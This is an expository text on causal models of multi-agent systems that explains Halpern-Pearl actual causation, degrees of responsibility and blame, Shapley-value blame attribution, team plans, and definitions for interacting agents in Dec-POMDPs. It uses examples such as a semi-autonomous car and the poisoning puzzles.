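# Causal models of multi-agent systems with uncertain contexts and learned policies

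## Causal models, contexts and policies

A causal model of a multi-agent system describes how the actions of several agents, together with events in their surroundings, produce an outcome. The agents can be people, robots or computer programs. After an accident or a near miss, an investigator can use such a model to work out which actions caused the outcome and how much responsibility each agent bears. This kind of investigation concerns actual causation, which is about what caused a particular event, rather than general causal claims such as "ice causes falls".

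Besides a record of events, the investigator needs to know the background circumstances and the rules by which the agents act. Most of the theory of actual causation assumes both are known. With AI agents, the investigator often doesn't fully know either, because chance and unlogged events hide the circumstances, and the rules are encoded in trained networks and nobody wrote them down.

### Variables, equations and a car

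A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. The exogenous variables stand for background factors whose causes lie outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous and has one equation, which gives its value in terms of the other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and a model together with a context is a causal setting, written (M, u). The models here are acyclic, meaning that no variable influences itself, even through other variables. The equations therefore have exactly one solution in each context, which can be found by solving them one after another.

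Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use the example of a semi-autonomous car that a human driver and a driving assistant control jointly. Two exogenous variables make up the context: U_O (whether there is an obstacle on the route) and U_Att (whether the driver is paying attention). All variables take the value 1 for true or 0 for false, and the symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". The equations are:

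- O := U_O (there is an obstacle)
- Att := U_Att (the driver is attentive)
- HD := ¬O ∨ (O ∧ ¬Att) (the human driver keeps driving)
- ODS := O (the obstacle detection system sends a signal)
- DA := HD ∧ ¬ODS (the driving assistant keeps driving)
- Col := DA ∧ HD ∧ O (there is a collision)

For the driver and the assistant, the value 1 means driving on and 0 means braking. A collision occurs only if there is an obstacle and neither agent brakes.

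In the context (1, 0), there is an obstacle (O = 1) and the driver is distracted (Att = 0), so the driver keeps going (HD = 1). The detector signals (ODS = 1), the assistant brakes (DA = 0), and there is no collision (Col = 0). None of the four possible contexts leads to a collision, so the interesting question is what prevented one.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. The notation [DA ← 1]Col means that there would be a collision if something forced the assistant to keep driving. Because the equations run in only one direction, forcing the assistant to keep driving can change whether the car crashes, but not whether there was an obstacle or what the driver did. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls fixing a variable's value a hard intervention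 and distinguishes it from a soft one, which gives the variable a different rule. Replacing the assistant's software with a more cautious version would be a soft intervention.

A counterfactual combines an intervention with evidence about what actually happened. The standard procedure has three steps. The first, traditionally called abduction, is to update the probabilities of the contexts on the evidence. The second, action, is to make the intervention, and the third, prediction, is to solve the altered model. Suppose a car's log shows that there was an obstacle, the assistant braked and the car did not crash, but has no record of the driver's pedal. Drivers pay attention on 80% of trips, whether or not there is an obstacle. Would the car have crashed if the assistant had kept driving?

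The log fits the contexts (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally well, so abduction leaves the probability of an attentive driver at 0.8. Setting DA to 1 leads to a collision in (1, 0), where nobody else brakes, but not in (1, 1), where the driver brakes. The car would therefore have crashed with probability 0.2, though with a pedal sensor the answer would have been a definite yes or no.

### But-for causes and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition

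The oldest test of actual causation, familiar from law, is the but-for test. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the event. Kerkhove and colleagues find two but-for causes of the absence of a collision when there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. One is the assistant's braking, since [DA ← 1]Col holds. The other is the detector's signal, because without it both the assistant and the driver would drive on.

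The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. In a stock philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and shatters it. Billy's throw is accurate too, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's. Her throw is therefore not a but-for cause, although nearly everyone would say that it broke the bottle.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who developed the structural-model framework, proposed a definition in 2001 to handle such cases and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then gave the simpler version that much later work uses. Let X be one or more endogenous variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. The symbol ⊨ means "it is true in this causal setting that". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

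- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There are a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w\*, and an alternative setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ. Changing the candidate, while holding the variables in W at the values they actually had, makes the outcome go away.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

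If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The values that show AC2 holds are called the *witness*. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, the model needs extra variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, so we can hold that fact fixed while supposing that Suzy never threw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way cannot make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever Billy does.

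The same problem arises in the car example when the driver is distracted but the road is clear. Intuitively, the car avoided a crash because there was nothing to hit. But under the but-for test, the absence of an obstacle is not a cause, because if there had been one, the detector would have signalled and the assistant would have braked. If we instead hold the detector at its actual value of no signal (ODS = 0), adding an obstacle makes the car crash, so the absence of an obstacle is an actual cause of there being no collision.

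When the obstacle is present again and the driver is attentive, the driver brakes, the detector signals and the assistant brakes. The detector's signal is the same as in the distracted case, and it is enough by itself to make the assistant brake. But setting DA to 1 no longer produces a collision, even with other variables held at their actual values, because the driver has stopped the car. The assistant's braking is therefore not by itself a cause of avoiding the collision. Neither is the driver's, since the assistant would have braked anyway. Changing both acts together does produce a collision, so HD = 0 and DA = 0 form a joint cause, and each act is only part of it.

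Working through the equations for every context gives the following verdicts.

| Context | Driver | Assistant | Causes of there being no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, distracted driver (1, 0) | drives on | brakes | The detector's signal and the assistant's braking, each a but-for cause |
| Obstacle, attentive driver (1, 1) | brakes | brakes | Only joint causes: the driver's attention or braking, paired with the detector's signal or the assistant's braking |
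| Clear road, distracted driver (0, 0) | drives on | drives on | The absence of an obstacle, holding the detector silent |
| Clear road, attentive driver (0, 1) | drives on | drives on | The absence of an obstacle, holding the detector silent and the driver driving on |

In both rows the detector signals and the assistant brakes, but the braking is a but-for cause in the first row and only part of a cause in the second. An investigator who knows that the detector signalled and the assistant braked, but not what the driver did, therefore does not know whether the braking was a but-for cause.

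Some of these verdicts depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently. The witness in the last row is strange because it has an attentive driver heading straight into an obstacle. One remedy Halpern discusses is to rank scenarios by how normal they are and disregard witnesses less normal than what actually happened. The choice of variables matters too. The attentive-driver case has the same structure as a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each sufficient, where the definition also yields one joint cause. But if the model also has variables for the way the fire started (lightning alone, match alone, or both together), lightning and match each become full causes.

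Whether an act counts as a cause also depends on the version of the definition. The 2001 and 2005 versions allow contingencies in which other variables take values they did not actually have. If the attentive driver had not braked, the assistant's braking would have been decisive, so these versions count it as a cause on its own. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses the 2001 version to define an act's degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close the act came to being decisive. Halpern does not claim to have proved any version right, and thinks the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

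### An agent's equation is its policy

Three of the car's equations describe agents (the driver, the detector and the assistant). Each equation takes the information available to the agent and returns an action. The assistant's equation, for instance, amounts to the rule "keep driving if the driver does and the detector is silent, otherwise brake". Such a rule is called a policy, and giving every agent a policy turns a description of a multi-agent system into a causal model that can be solved.

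The car's policies are deterministic, but many artificial agents choose at random among their options. In general, a policy π gives the probability π(a | ι) of each action a in each information state ι, which is the input the agent acts on, such as its memory and latest observations. A structural model can include such a policy if we move the randomness into the context. Suppose the assistant brakes on 95% of the detector's signals. We can then add an exogenous variable U_DA that takes a random value between 0 and 1, so that the assistant brakes on a signal if U_DA is below 0.95. In a run with an obstacle, a distracted driver and U_DA = 0.97, the car crashes.

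Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, do this for agents who act repeatedly over time, each seeing only part of the situation. At each time step t they write:

- S_t = g(S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, U) for the state of the world, which depends on the previous state and everyone's previous actions
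- O_t = g(S_t, U) for what the agents observe
- I_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t−1}, A_{i,t−1}, O_{i,t}, U) for agent i's information state
- A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U) for agent i's action, which is its policy

Each equation has its own function g and its own noise variable U. The context is now the full list of random draws, and it again determines one trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. But the context has become very large, and most of it could not be recorded in any log.

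The probabilities in a policy also do not determine the equation. Suppose the assistant brakes half the time on a faint signal and half the time on a late one, and that on one occasion it braked on a faint signal. Whether it would have braked had the signal been late depends on the equation. If it brakes on either signal whenever a single draw, U_DA, is below 0.5, it certainly would have. If it brakes on low draws for faint signals and on high draws for late ones, it certainly would not have. If there is a separate draw for each kind of signal, the probability is one half. All three equations reproduce the assistant's behaviour perfectly, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Hammond and colleagues note that a given policy typically has infinitely many such equations, and they adopt separate draws as a convention where nobody knows the real mechanism.

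A training process, rather than a programmer, sets a learned policy, so an investigator usually has to estimate the policy from examples of the agent's behaviour. If the assistant braked on 19 of 20 recorded signals, its true rate may well be 95%, but it may also be 85%. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that a policy produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally frozen once training ends, but that retraining in a different environment would produce a different one. The question "what if the car had no detector?" can therefore mean two things. If someone disconnects the detector on a finished car, the assistant keeps its existing policy. If the manufacturer had trained the assistant without a detector, its policy would probably have been different, and an investigator who changes only the detector's equation will get the wrong answer.

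### Dividing a total among agents

Identifying causes does not yet say how to divide a loss among the agents who contributed to it. A common tool for this is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as an agent's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S can achieve. With n agents, the share of agent i is

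βᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i, if the agents arrive in random order.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) applies this formula to blame. There, v(S) is how much the team's average performance would have improved if the members of S had switched to the best policies available to them while the others kept their own.

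In a hypothetical fleet of cars like the one above, the drivers, detectors and assistants are fallible, and there are ten collisions in a year. In five of them, the detector missed the obstacle, so only the driver could have braked in time. In two, the driver could not see the obstacle, so only the assistant could have braked in time. In the other three, either could have. Improving only the driver's policy would have prevented eight collisions, improving only the assistant's would have prevented five, and improving both would have prevented all ten.

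If the driver joins first, the driver accounts for 8 and the assistant adds 2. If the assistant joins first, the assistant accounts for 5 and the driver adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives the driver 6.5 and the assistant 3.5. Each agent's share is the number of collisions that only it could have prevented, plus half of the three that either could have prevented. The Shapley value is the only method that always distributes the whole total, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and makes each agent's share depend only on its own marginal contributions and never fall when they rise.

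### What is unknown, and to whom

Everything so far has assumed a known context and known policies. Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that their results, which connect causes in a model with agents' strategies, hold for one context at a time and only for deterministic models. In real cases, the context may be unknown, as when the log has no record of the driver's pedal. A policy may also be unknown, or it might change with the circumstances that the investigator wants to vary.

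It also matters whether the agent or the investigator is ignorant. An agent's ignorance before it acts affects whether it is fair to blame the agent. Chockler and Halpern assume complete knowledge of the facts when they assign responsibility, but they define the degree of blame as responsibility averaged over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. They add that a court may care less about what a doctor knew of a drug's side effects than about what the doctor should have known. An investigator's ignorance after the event limits what anyone can establish about the case. Triantafyllou and colleagues address this problem in their 2021 work on blame. The agents acted on definite policies, but whoever assigns the blame has only an estimate of those policies.

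If a pedal sensor found a week after the near miss shows that the driver had braked, the investigator must withdraw the finding that the assistant's braking was a but-for cause, but this new evidence doesn't change the information the assistant had when it braked.

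## Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's 2004 definition of blame builds on their definition of responsibility, which applies to a single, fully known causal setting.

### How close an act came to being decisive

Suppose that X = x is a cause of φ in (M, u) under the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Its degree of responsibility is

dr((M, u), X = x, φ) = 1/(k + 1),

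where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values would have to change to make the act decisive. The changes must leave the outcome as it was for as long as the act stays the same. A but-for cause needs no changes, so its degree is 1. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one winning vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes has degree 1. Degrees of responsibility therefore need not add up to 1, whereas Shapley values always divide a fixed total. A lone voter who wins an election 1–0 gets the same degree as one of a hundred voters who win 100–99, although the second might feel less responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

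Suzy's and Billy's degrees of responsibility depend on the model. If it has no variables for whose rock hits the bottle, each throw becomes decisive once we remove the other, so both have degree 1/2. Once we add those variables, Billy's throw has degree 0 and Suzy's has degree 1, because holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit requires no changes. But if Suzy then doesn't throw, Billy misses an intact bottle despite his perfect aim. If we rule out this contingency as unreasonable, we have to suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree is 1/2.

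Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, admits that counting changes is a naive measure. Suppose two voters with blocks of 8 and 3 votes both support the winner. If they cannot split their blocks, only the larger block is a cause. If they can, the smaller block becomes decisive when the larger one splits 4–4, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. A single vote alongside a block of 1,000 would have the same degree. Halpern considers giving variables different weights, or making responsibility fall exponentially with the number of changes. Another option is to count how many of the possible changes make a vote decisive, which gives the smaller block 3/8. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says the original measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. But Halpern cites experiments suggesting that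 people also consider how many ways there are to reach a decisive position.

### Averaging over what the agent thought possible

An agent can be unsure about the facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, and about how the world works, such as whether a drug harms people who do. In a causal model, the context settles the facts and the equations describe how the world works. An epistemic state (K, Pr) covers both kinds of uncertainty, because K is the set of causal settings (M, u) that the agent considers possible and Pr gives the probability of each. The degree of blame for doing X = x is the expected degree of responsibility:

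db(K, Pr, X ← x, φ) = Σ dr((M_{X←x}, u), X = x, φ) × Pr((M, u)),

where the sum runs over all the settings in K. The model M_{X←x} is M after an intervention that makes the agent perform the act. The probabilities are those from before the act, but the responsibility is what the agent would bear after performing it.

In Chockler and Halpern's main example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. Each marksman considers ten settings equally likely and is responsible in only one of them, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

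An agent can also have full responsibility for an outcome and no blame, or the reverse. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and blame 0 if he is certain that it is in someone else's rifle, while a marksman with a blank has responsibility 0 and blame 1 if he is certain that he has the live bullet. Chockler and Halpern also discuss a child who pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child is fully responsible but probably has no blame, because he did not think this could happen.

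The same calculation works for good outcomes, although "credit" is then a better word than "blame". When there is an obstacle in front of the semi-autonomous car, the detector's signal has degree of responsibility 1 for avoiding a collision if the driver is distracted. If the driver is attentive, the degree is 1/2, because the signal would have been decisive if the driver had kept going. The detector gets no information about the driver, so if drivers are attentive on 80% of trips, the signal's expected responsibility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6. If we later learn that this driver braked, the signal's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but its expected responsibility given what the detector knew is still 0.6.

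The result also depends on which contingencies we allow. Suppose that Suzy considers four settings equally likely before she throws:

- Billy has already broken the bottle (responsibility 0).
- Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit at once (1/2).
- Suzy's rock gets there before Billy's (1).
- Billy does not throw (1).

Her degree of blame is 5/8. If we rule out the contingency in which Billy misses, her responsibility in the third setting is 1/2, and her blame is also 1/2.

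### Putting unknown equations into the context

In another of Halpern's examples, a forest burns after lightning strikes, and an arsonist may have dropped a match. Either one might have been enough to start the fire, or the wood might have been so wet that it took both. A single exogenous variable U = (i, j, k) represents these possibilities, where i is 1 if lightning strikes, j is 1 if the arsonist drops a match, and k is the number of sources the fire needs. If L stands for lightning and MD for the match, the equation for the fire is max(L, MD) when k = 1 and min(L, MD) when k = 2.

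Someone considers three contexts equally likely.

| Context | Meaning | Responsibility of the match | Responsibility if the arsonist is made to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | Lightning, no match, one source is enough | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Lightning and match, one source is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1, 2) | Lightning and match, both are needed | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Halpern gives the degree of blame as 1/2, which is the right expectation for an observer who doesn't know whether the arsonist dropped a match. But the formal definition averages over models in which the agent performs the act, so an arsonist who drops a match while unsure which of these contexts holds has a degree of blame of 2/3.

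The variable k stands for uncertainty about an equation, although it is formally part of the context. Halpern notes that we can always represent such uncertainty this way. If several candidate models have the same variables, we can add an exogenous variable that identifies the correct model and make every equation depend on it. Every term in the sum for blame stays the same, because contingencies change only endogenous variables. For a single act, then, blame is the same whether we write the uncertainty as several models or as one model with a larger context.

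It does make a difference when agents act repeatedly and learn. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, assume that there is one true model, which is fixed but unknown to the agent, while chance draws a new context in every period. The agent knows the probabilities of the contexts, and updates its beliefs about the models by Bayes' rule. After an observation o, the new probability of a model M is

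μ(M) π(M, o) / Σ μ(M′) π(M′, o),

where μ(M) is its previous probability, π(M, o) is the probability that it would produce the observation, and the sum runs over all the candidate models. Even an agent that learned the true model could not predict the next outcome with certainty, because the context would still be random.

Suppose an arsonist is sure that lightning will strike, and thinks it equally likely that a fire needs one source or two. Dropping a match then has degree of blame 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. Before the arsonist acts, lightning alone burns down a similar forest. If the number of sources needed varies independently from day to day, this fire says nothing about the next one, and the blame is still 3/4. But if the number is a fixed fact about such forests, the arsonist now knows that one source is enough, and the blame falls to 1/2. A model that simply lists k as part of the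 context does not tell us which calculation is right. (The blame falls even though a match has turned out to be more dangerous, because the lightning would have burned the forest anyway.)

Experience doesn't always correct a false model. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual every morning in the belief that the sun will not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as the tribe's model predicts, so the tribe never learns that the ritual is unnecessary. In contrast, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, not realizing that people will breed them. The number of cobras rises, which the governor's model cannot explain, so the governor has to abandon it. Relative to the governor's original beliefs, the degree of blame for the extra cobras is 0, since the only model the governor considered ruled them out. The degree of blame would be much higher if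 the governor offered the same bounty again.

Beliefs may also never settle. In a third example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, left and right, which both succeed half the time. The agent considers only two models. In one, left succeeds 75% of the time and right 50%, and in the other these rates are swapped. If the agent keeps choosing right, it eventually concludes from the results that left must be the 75% action, and if it keeps choosing left, it concludes the opposite. So it never stops switching. The agent's degree of blame for a failure would therefore depend on what it believed at that point.

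### Whose probabilities count

The definition works with any epistemic state, so whoever applies it has to choose one. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, who dies of its side effects. The doctor did not know about the side effects, so the degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the side effects were well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had. Chockler and Halpern think actual beliefs matter for judging intent, and Halpern adds that the beliefs someone should have had may be more appropriate for assessing liability.

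A judge can also use probabilities based on what came to light after the event, which may give a different answer. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a farmer's insecticide spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before the spraying, there is a 10% chance that it will make the difference, so the degree of blame is 1/10. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying made the difference is 10% out of 30%, so the expected responsibility is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, the expected damage is $30 before the spraying and $100 after the neighbour falls ill. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated all three epistemic states as relevant: the agent's actual one before the act, the one the agent should have had, and the one after the event.

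After choosing which epistemic state to use, an investigator still has to find out what it was. Halpern notes that companies and defendants sometimes delete emails to hide what they knew. For a trained network, there may be no record of beliefs in the first place. An investigator can still work out a probability distribution from the information the network received, as with the car's detector, but this is closer to what the network should have believed than to what it did believe.

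Judging an agent by better beliefs also differs from asking whether better beliefs would have changed what it did. To find out whether the doctor would have chosen another drug after learning about the side effects, we have to intervene on a belief. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, point out that standard causal models have no straightforward way to do so. They propose a more general definition that can handle beliefs: A is a cause of B if there is some true fact C such that B would not have happened if A had been false and C had still been true. As in the modified definition, A must also be minimal. But the definition only works in a framework that already specifies what would follow if someone's beliefs were different.

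Judging a decision morally requires more than the degree of blame, even when the probabilities are right. Chockler and Halpern say that Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that a moral judgment of his decision must also consider the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later added a utility function to the epistemic state in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018).

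### Blame within a team

Members of a team are often unsure whether the others will do their part. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan turn a team's plan into a causal model so that they can apply the same definitions when the plan fails. For each task, the model has variables for whether earlier work has made the task possible, whether the agent in charge intends to do it, and whether it gets done. A task gets done if it is possible and the agent intends to do it. Exogenous variables determine the agents' intentions.

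Alechina and colleagues use the modified definition of causation, which needs a slightly different formula for responsibility. A variable's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of variables in the joint cause and variables held fixed in the witness. In the 11–0 election, any six votes for the winner form a joint cause, so each vote still has degree 1/6. An agent that controls m of the variables in the cause has degree m/k. Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt this way of scoring whole agents to their model of repeated decisions.

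One of the plans is for road works. A contractor, a2, has to do some preparatory work, a1 then has to lay cables, and a2 has to surface the road. None of this happens. We know that a2 was unwilling to do either of its tasks, because nothing prevented it. But a1 never had a chance to lay the cables, so we cannot tell whether it would have.

If a1 was willing, a2's two refusals are the whole cause, so a2's degree of responsibility is 1 and a1's is 0. If a1 was also unwilling, the cause has three parts, and the degrees are 2/3 for a2 and 1/3 for a1. If p is the probability that a1 was unwilling, a1's blame is p/3 and a2's is 1 − p/3. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents are willing unless there is explicit evidence that they are not, which makes p = 0 and puts all the blame on a2. This seems fair to a1, but it means that a2's blame depends on whether a1 was willing, even though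 that made no difference to events. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law often takes a different view, in which the presence of a second wrongdoer does not reduce the first one's responsibility.

Suppose the plan has only two tasks, laying cables and surfacing the road, and a2 decides not to surface the road. Its responsibility for the failure is 1 if a1 lays the cables and 1/2 if a1 doesn't. If a2 thinks there is a 90% chance that a1 will lay them, its degree of blame is 0.95. If it thinks the chance is 20%, its degree of blame is 0.6. In a team of n agents with one essential task each, an agent who stays at home because it is certain that everyone else will has a degree of blame of 1/n. An agent can therefore reduce its blame by expecting its colleagues not to do their tasks, so there is good reason to ask what it should have believed about them.

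Team plans are easier to analyze than most models because their equations never contain "not", so a computer can quickly check whether a given set of refusals is a cause. Finding the degree of responsibility is still NP-complete in general, which means no efficient method is known. But if there is only one way to make each task possible, as in the road works, a computer can find both responsibility and blame in polynomial time.

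This method treats each agent's intentions as background facts that do not depend on what the other agents do. It can represent a contractor who stays at home expecting the others to do the same, but not one who would have turned up after seeing the others at work.

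## Causes when agents react to each other

A contractor who turns up only after seeing the others at work has a policy that responds to what they do. If we change one agent's act in a model of such a team, later acts may change too. A test for causation must either allow these changes or hold the later acts fixed. This choice affects which acts count as causes, even when we know the context and all the policies.

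### Turning repeated decisions into a causal model

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a standard model of agents who act over several time steps without seeing the whole situation. At each step, every agent chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agents' joint action. Each agent then gets its own observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. It combines this observation with its previous information state and action to form a new information state, which its policy takes as input.

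The probabilities in a Dec-POMDP describe how often something would happen over many runs, but not what would have happened in one particular run if an agent had acted differently. To work that out, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) replace the probabilities with the four equations shown earlier, each with its own independent noise term. We can then replay a run with one action changed and all the noise terms kept the same. The other agents keep their policies but apply them to new information states, so they may act differently.

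Any Dec-POMDP can be written this way. The probabilities do not determine the equations, so the 2022 paper picks one family of them. It also assumes that the noise terms are fully known, although an investigator would usually have to infer them.

### Two poisonings

In one of the paper's examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, so does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Let P₁ and P₂ be 1 if the assassin adds poison at the first and second chance, respectively, and let D be 1 if the victim dies. The relevant equations are P₂ := ¬P₁ and D := P₁ ∨ P₂.

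The first dose is not a but-for cause by itself, because without it the assassin would have used the second chance. To save the victim, we have to remove the first dose and also stop the assassin from adding a second. The but-for cause is therefore poisoning the water at the first chance together with *not* poisoning it at the second. This is odd, because not poisoning the water can hardly have contributed to the death. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this problem by letting us hold P₂ at its actual value of 0 as a contingency, which makes the first dose a cause on its own.

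In the other example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. The assassin sees which drink has the antidote and poisons the other. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. On this occasion the antidote goes into the water and the poison into the wine, and the victim dies.

The assassin's choice to poison the wine is a but-for cause of the death, because poison in the water would have been harmless. The bodyguard's choice to put the antidote in the water is not a but-for cause, because if the antidote had been in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. But the modified Halpern-Pearl definition lets us keep the poison in the wine while we move the antidote there too. The victim then survives, so the bodyguard's choice also counts as a cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over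 the outcome, since the assassin would always have poisoned the unprotected drink.

### Conditions on what the agents knew

The assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a test for causation should consider the information on which agents acted as well as their actions. They propose two requirements:

- **Counterfactual eligibility:** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state at that moment is the same in the actual run and in the counterfactual run where the outcome goes away.
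- **Actual cause-witness minimality:** The cause and the contingency must be minimal together. If some of their actions would be enough to form a cause and contingency, the rest do not belong. (The modified Halpern-Pearl definition only requires the cause itself to be minimal.)

Their own definition takes a but-for cause and sorts its actions into a cause and a contingency. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, restate it as five conditions. A set of actions A = a is an actual cause of φ in (M, u), under the contingency W = w′, if:

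- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ A = a and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The actions and the outcome happened.
- **AC2:** There is an alternative setting a′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [A ← a′, W ← w′]¬φ.
- **AC3:** A and W together are minimal with respect to AC1 and AC2.
- **AC4:** For every action in A, the agent's information state is the same in the actual and the counterfactual run.
- **AC5:** For every action in W, the agent's information state is different in the two runs.

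In the case of the assassin with two chances, the smallest set of actions that must change to save the victim contains both P₁ and P₂. The assassin has the same information at the first chance in both runs, but different information at the second, because the water is no longer poisoned. The first dose is therefore the cause, and the second decision is the contingency. In the antidote case, changing the assassin's choice is enough to save the victim, so a set containing both agents' choices is not minimal, and the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

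| Case | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin with two chances | The first dose and the later restraint, jointly | The first dose | The first dose |
| Antidote in one drink, poison in the other | The assassin's choice | The assassin's choice and the bodyguard's choice, each separately | The assassin's choice |

### Responsibility and the would-be repeat offender

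Persistence can reduce an agent's responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure. As in team plans, an agent with m actions in the cause has degree of responsibility m/k, where k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If the assassin would have given up after the first chance, the first dose is a cause without any contingency, and the degree is 1. If the assassin would have tried again, k is 2 and the degree is only 1/2 for the same death.

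To remove this discount, Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count an agent's own actions in the contingency toward k. The assassin's degree is then 1/(2 − 1) = 1 under both policies. But the discount remains if an accomplice, rather than the assassin, would have poisoned the water at the second chance. The contingency is then the accomplice's action, which still counts toward k, so the assassin's degree is 1/2.

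Chockler and Halpern's measure also uses only the cause that gives the agent the highest score. It ignores how many other ways the agent had to change the outcome. The new measure averages over all the pairs of a cause and a witness:

dᵢ = Σ_c b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ_c b_c,

where k_c leaves out agent i's own contingency actions and b_c is the weight of pair c. The weights are open to choice. We could count each distinct cause once, count every pair equally, or give more weight to changes that would have improved the result more.

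### What a defender of Halpern and Pearl could answer

Halpern had already discussed a similar antidote case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the assassin then poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, and the antidote is a cause of the survival under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Halpern agrees that this is counter-intuitive. He responds with the normality ranking mentioned earlier, which excludes the scenario where the assassin poisons coffee without an antidote in it. Halpern and Hitchcock had used such a ranking in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) for a simpler case, in which nobody poisons the coffee and the antidote is unnecessary.

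Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that normality does not help when the antidote is in one drink and the poison in the other. The victim can survive only if both are in the same drink, which is abnormal when the assassin can see where the antidote is and wants to kill. If we exclude every such scenario, neither the bodyguard nor the assassin counts as a cause, and the death has no cause.

A better defence is to choose different variables. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks later rejoin, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if a single variable records which track the train took, but it is a cause if "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, unless we also consider normality. Similarly, we could describe the assassin's options as "poison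 the protected drink" and "poison the unprotected drink", instead of "water" and "wine". If we hold the choice of the unprotected drink fixed, moving the antidote makes no difference, so the bodyguard is no longer a cause but the assassin still is.

This works, but the modeller has to know the assassin's policy to see that these are the right options. The new definition gives the same result with either description. Halpern prefers to handle the unnecessary antidote in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralized the poison. That is not enough here, because we could still keep the poison in the wine while changing the antidote variable.

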